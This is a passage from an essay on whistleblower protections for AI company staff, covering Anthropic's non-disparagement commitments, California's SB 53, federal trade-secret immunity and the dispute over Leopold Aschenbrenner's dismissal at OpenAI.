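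Another proposal might instead strengthen protection for staff who warn about a dangerous release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws but also to impose a duty of care on AI companies. If releasing an unreasonably dangerous model became illegal, a warning about such a release would also be a report of a suspected violation. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect those reports much better than they protect warnings about legal conduct.

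### What the companies promise

Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause it offers can't cover safety concerns or prevent anyone from revealing that the clause exists. It also promises to protect people who report breaches of its policy from retaliation.

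Anthropic had reason to be so specific, because some of its earlier severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that people who had signed such agreements were free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

These promises cover criticism but not the disclosure of confidential information. A former evaluator can say that Anthropic is being reckless, but may still break a confidentiality agreement by publishing the test results that led to that opinion. If the evaluator withholds the results, the company can reply that the criticism lacks evidence. SB 53 solves this problem only for covered employees who report their evidence to the authorities or to the right people inside the company. The law might allow an agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign, as long as it left him free to make those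 reports.

### Secrets and leaks

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A report about a model's hacking ability might describe flaws that nobody has fixed, and a report about a biological danger might explain how to get past the model's filters. If broad protection encouraged employees to publish such details, a warning could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Rivals could also learn how the company trains its models.

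The laws reduce the risk of exposing sensitive information mainly by limiting who can receive a report. California's Attorney General can pass an employee's report to other state bodies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The employee can also leave out the most dangerous details, for example by reporting that a filter fails on a fifth of dangerous requests without including the requests.

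Like ordinary whistleblower protections, the immunity in federal trade-secret law covers only people reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. It applies when they confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer for that purpose. An evaluator who uses SB 53 to report a danger that breaks no law can't be sure of that immunity. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers.

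A company may also worry that an employee who is about to lose their job will file a report to make dismissal harder. SB 53 lets the company dismiss someone for unrelated conduct but requires it to prove its reasons to a high standard, which will sometimes protect a bad employee. A manager who kept honest records of poor work before the report was filed should usually be able to meet that standard.

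It can be hard to tell whether an employee has leaked information or tried to warn people about a risk. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

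Clearer rules about whom employees may share information with would make such disputes less common. If a company named a few outside experts whom any employee could consult in confidence, staff would have less reason to choose their own, and the company would find it harder to call a consultation a leak. The second demand in the Right to Warn letter was similar. The assessors now working at OpenAI and Anthropic could do this job if OpenAI stopped limiting which employees they can talk to in private.
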